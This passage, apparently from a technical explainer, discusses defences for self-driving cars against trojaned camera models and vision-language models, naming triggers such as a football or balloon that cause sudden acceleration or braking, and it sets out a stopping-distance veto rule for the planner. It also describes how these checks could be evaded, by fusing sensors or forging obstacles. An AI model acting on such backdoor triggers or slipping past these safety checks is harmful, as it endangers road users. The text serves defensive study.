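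Lidar and radar can reveal objects that a camera model has missed. A rider reflects laser light whatever the colour of his jacket, so lidar could detect him even when BadDreamer's forecast omits him. Lidar could also expose a false object that a trojan had added to the camera image, because no reflection would come from that place. But neither sensor can distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, and neither would reveal the error when a VLM correctly identifies a football and then advises acceleration. The check is also much weaker if one network combines the data from all the sensors before any comparison, since a trojan could make that network ignore the lidar signal.

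A rule-based planner can veto a dangerous action even when every object has been detected correctly. The conventional planner that carries out a VLM's decisions could allow an acceleration only if the car would still be able to stop afterwards:

v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) < distance to the nearest obstacle

Here v is the car's speed, a the proposed acceleration, t the time until the planner checks again, and b the deceleration available for braking. In the earlier example, a car at 30 km/h needed about 17 m to stop after following a false instruction to accelerate for one second. If the planner checked ten times per second, the car would need about 6 m. With more frequent checks, the car can therefore follow a bad instruction for longer and still stop in time. A real rule would add a margin for brake delay and sensor error.

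This rule could block the acceleration that the football or balloon triggers. It would not block sudden braking, the other payload that Ni and colleagues tested, because braking always passes a test that covers only what is ahead. A second rule could limit braking when another vehicle is close behind, but it would need an exception for real emergencies, and an attacker could use a false obstacle to trigger that exception.

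The veto would also fail if a trojaned image-cleaning model changed a red light to green before the image reached the detector, unless the planner also received a reading of the light from the raw image.
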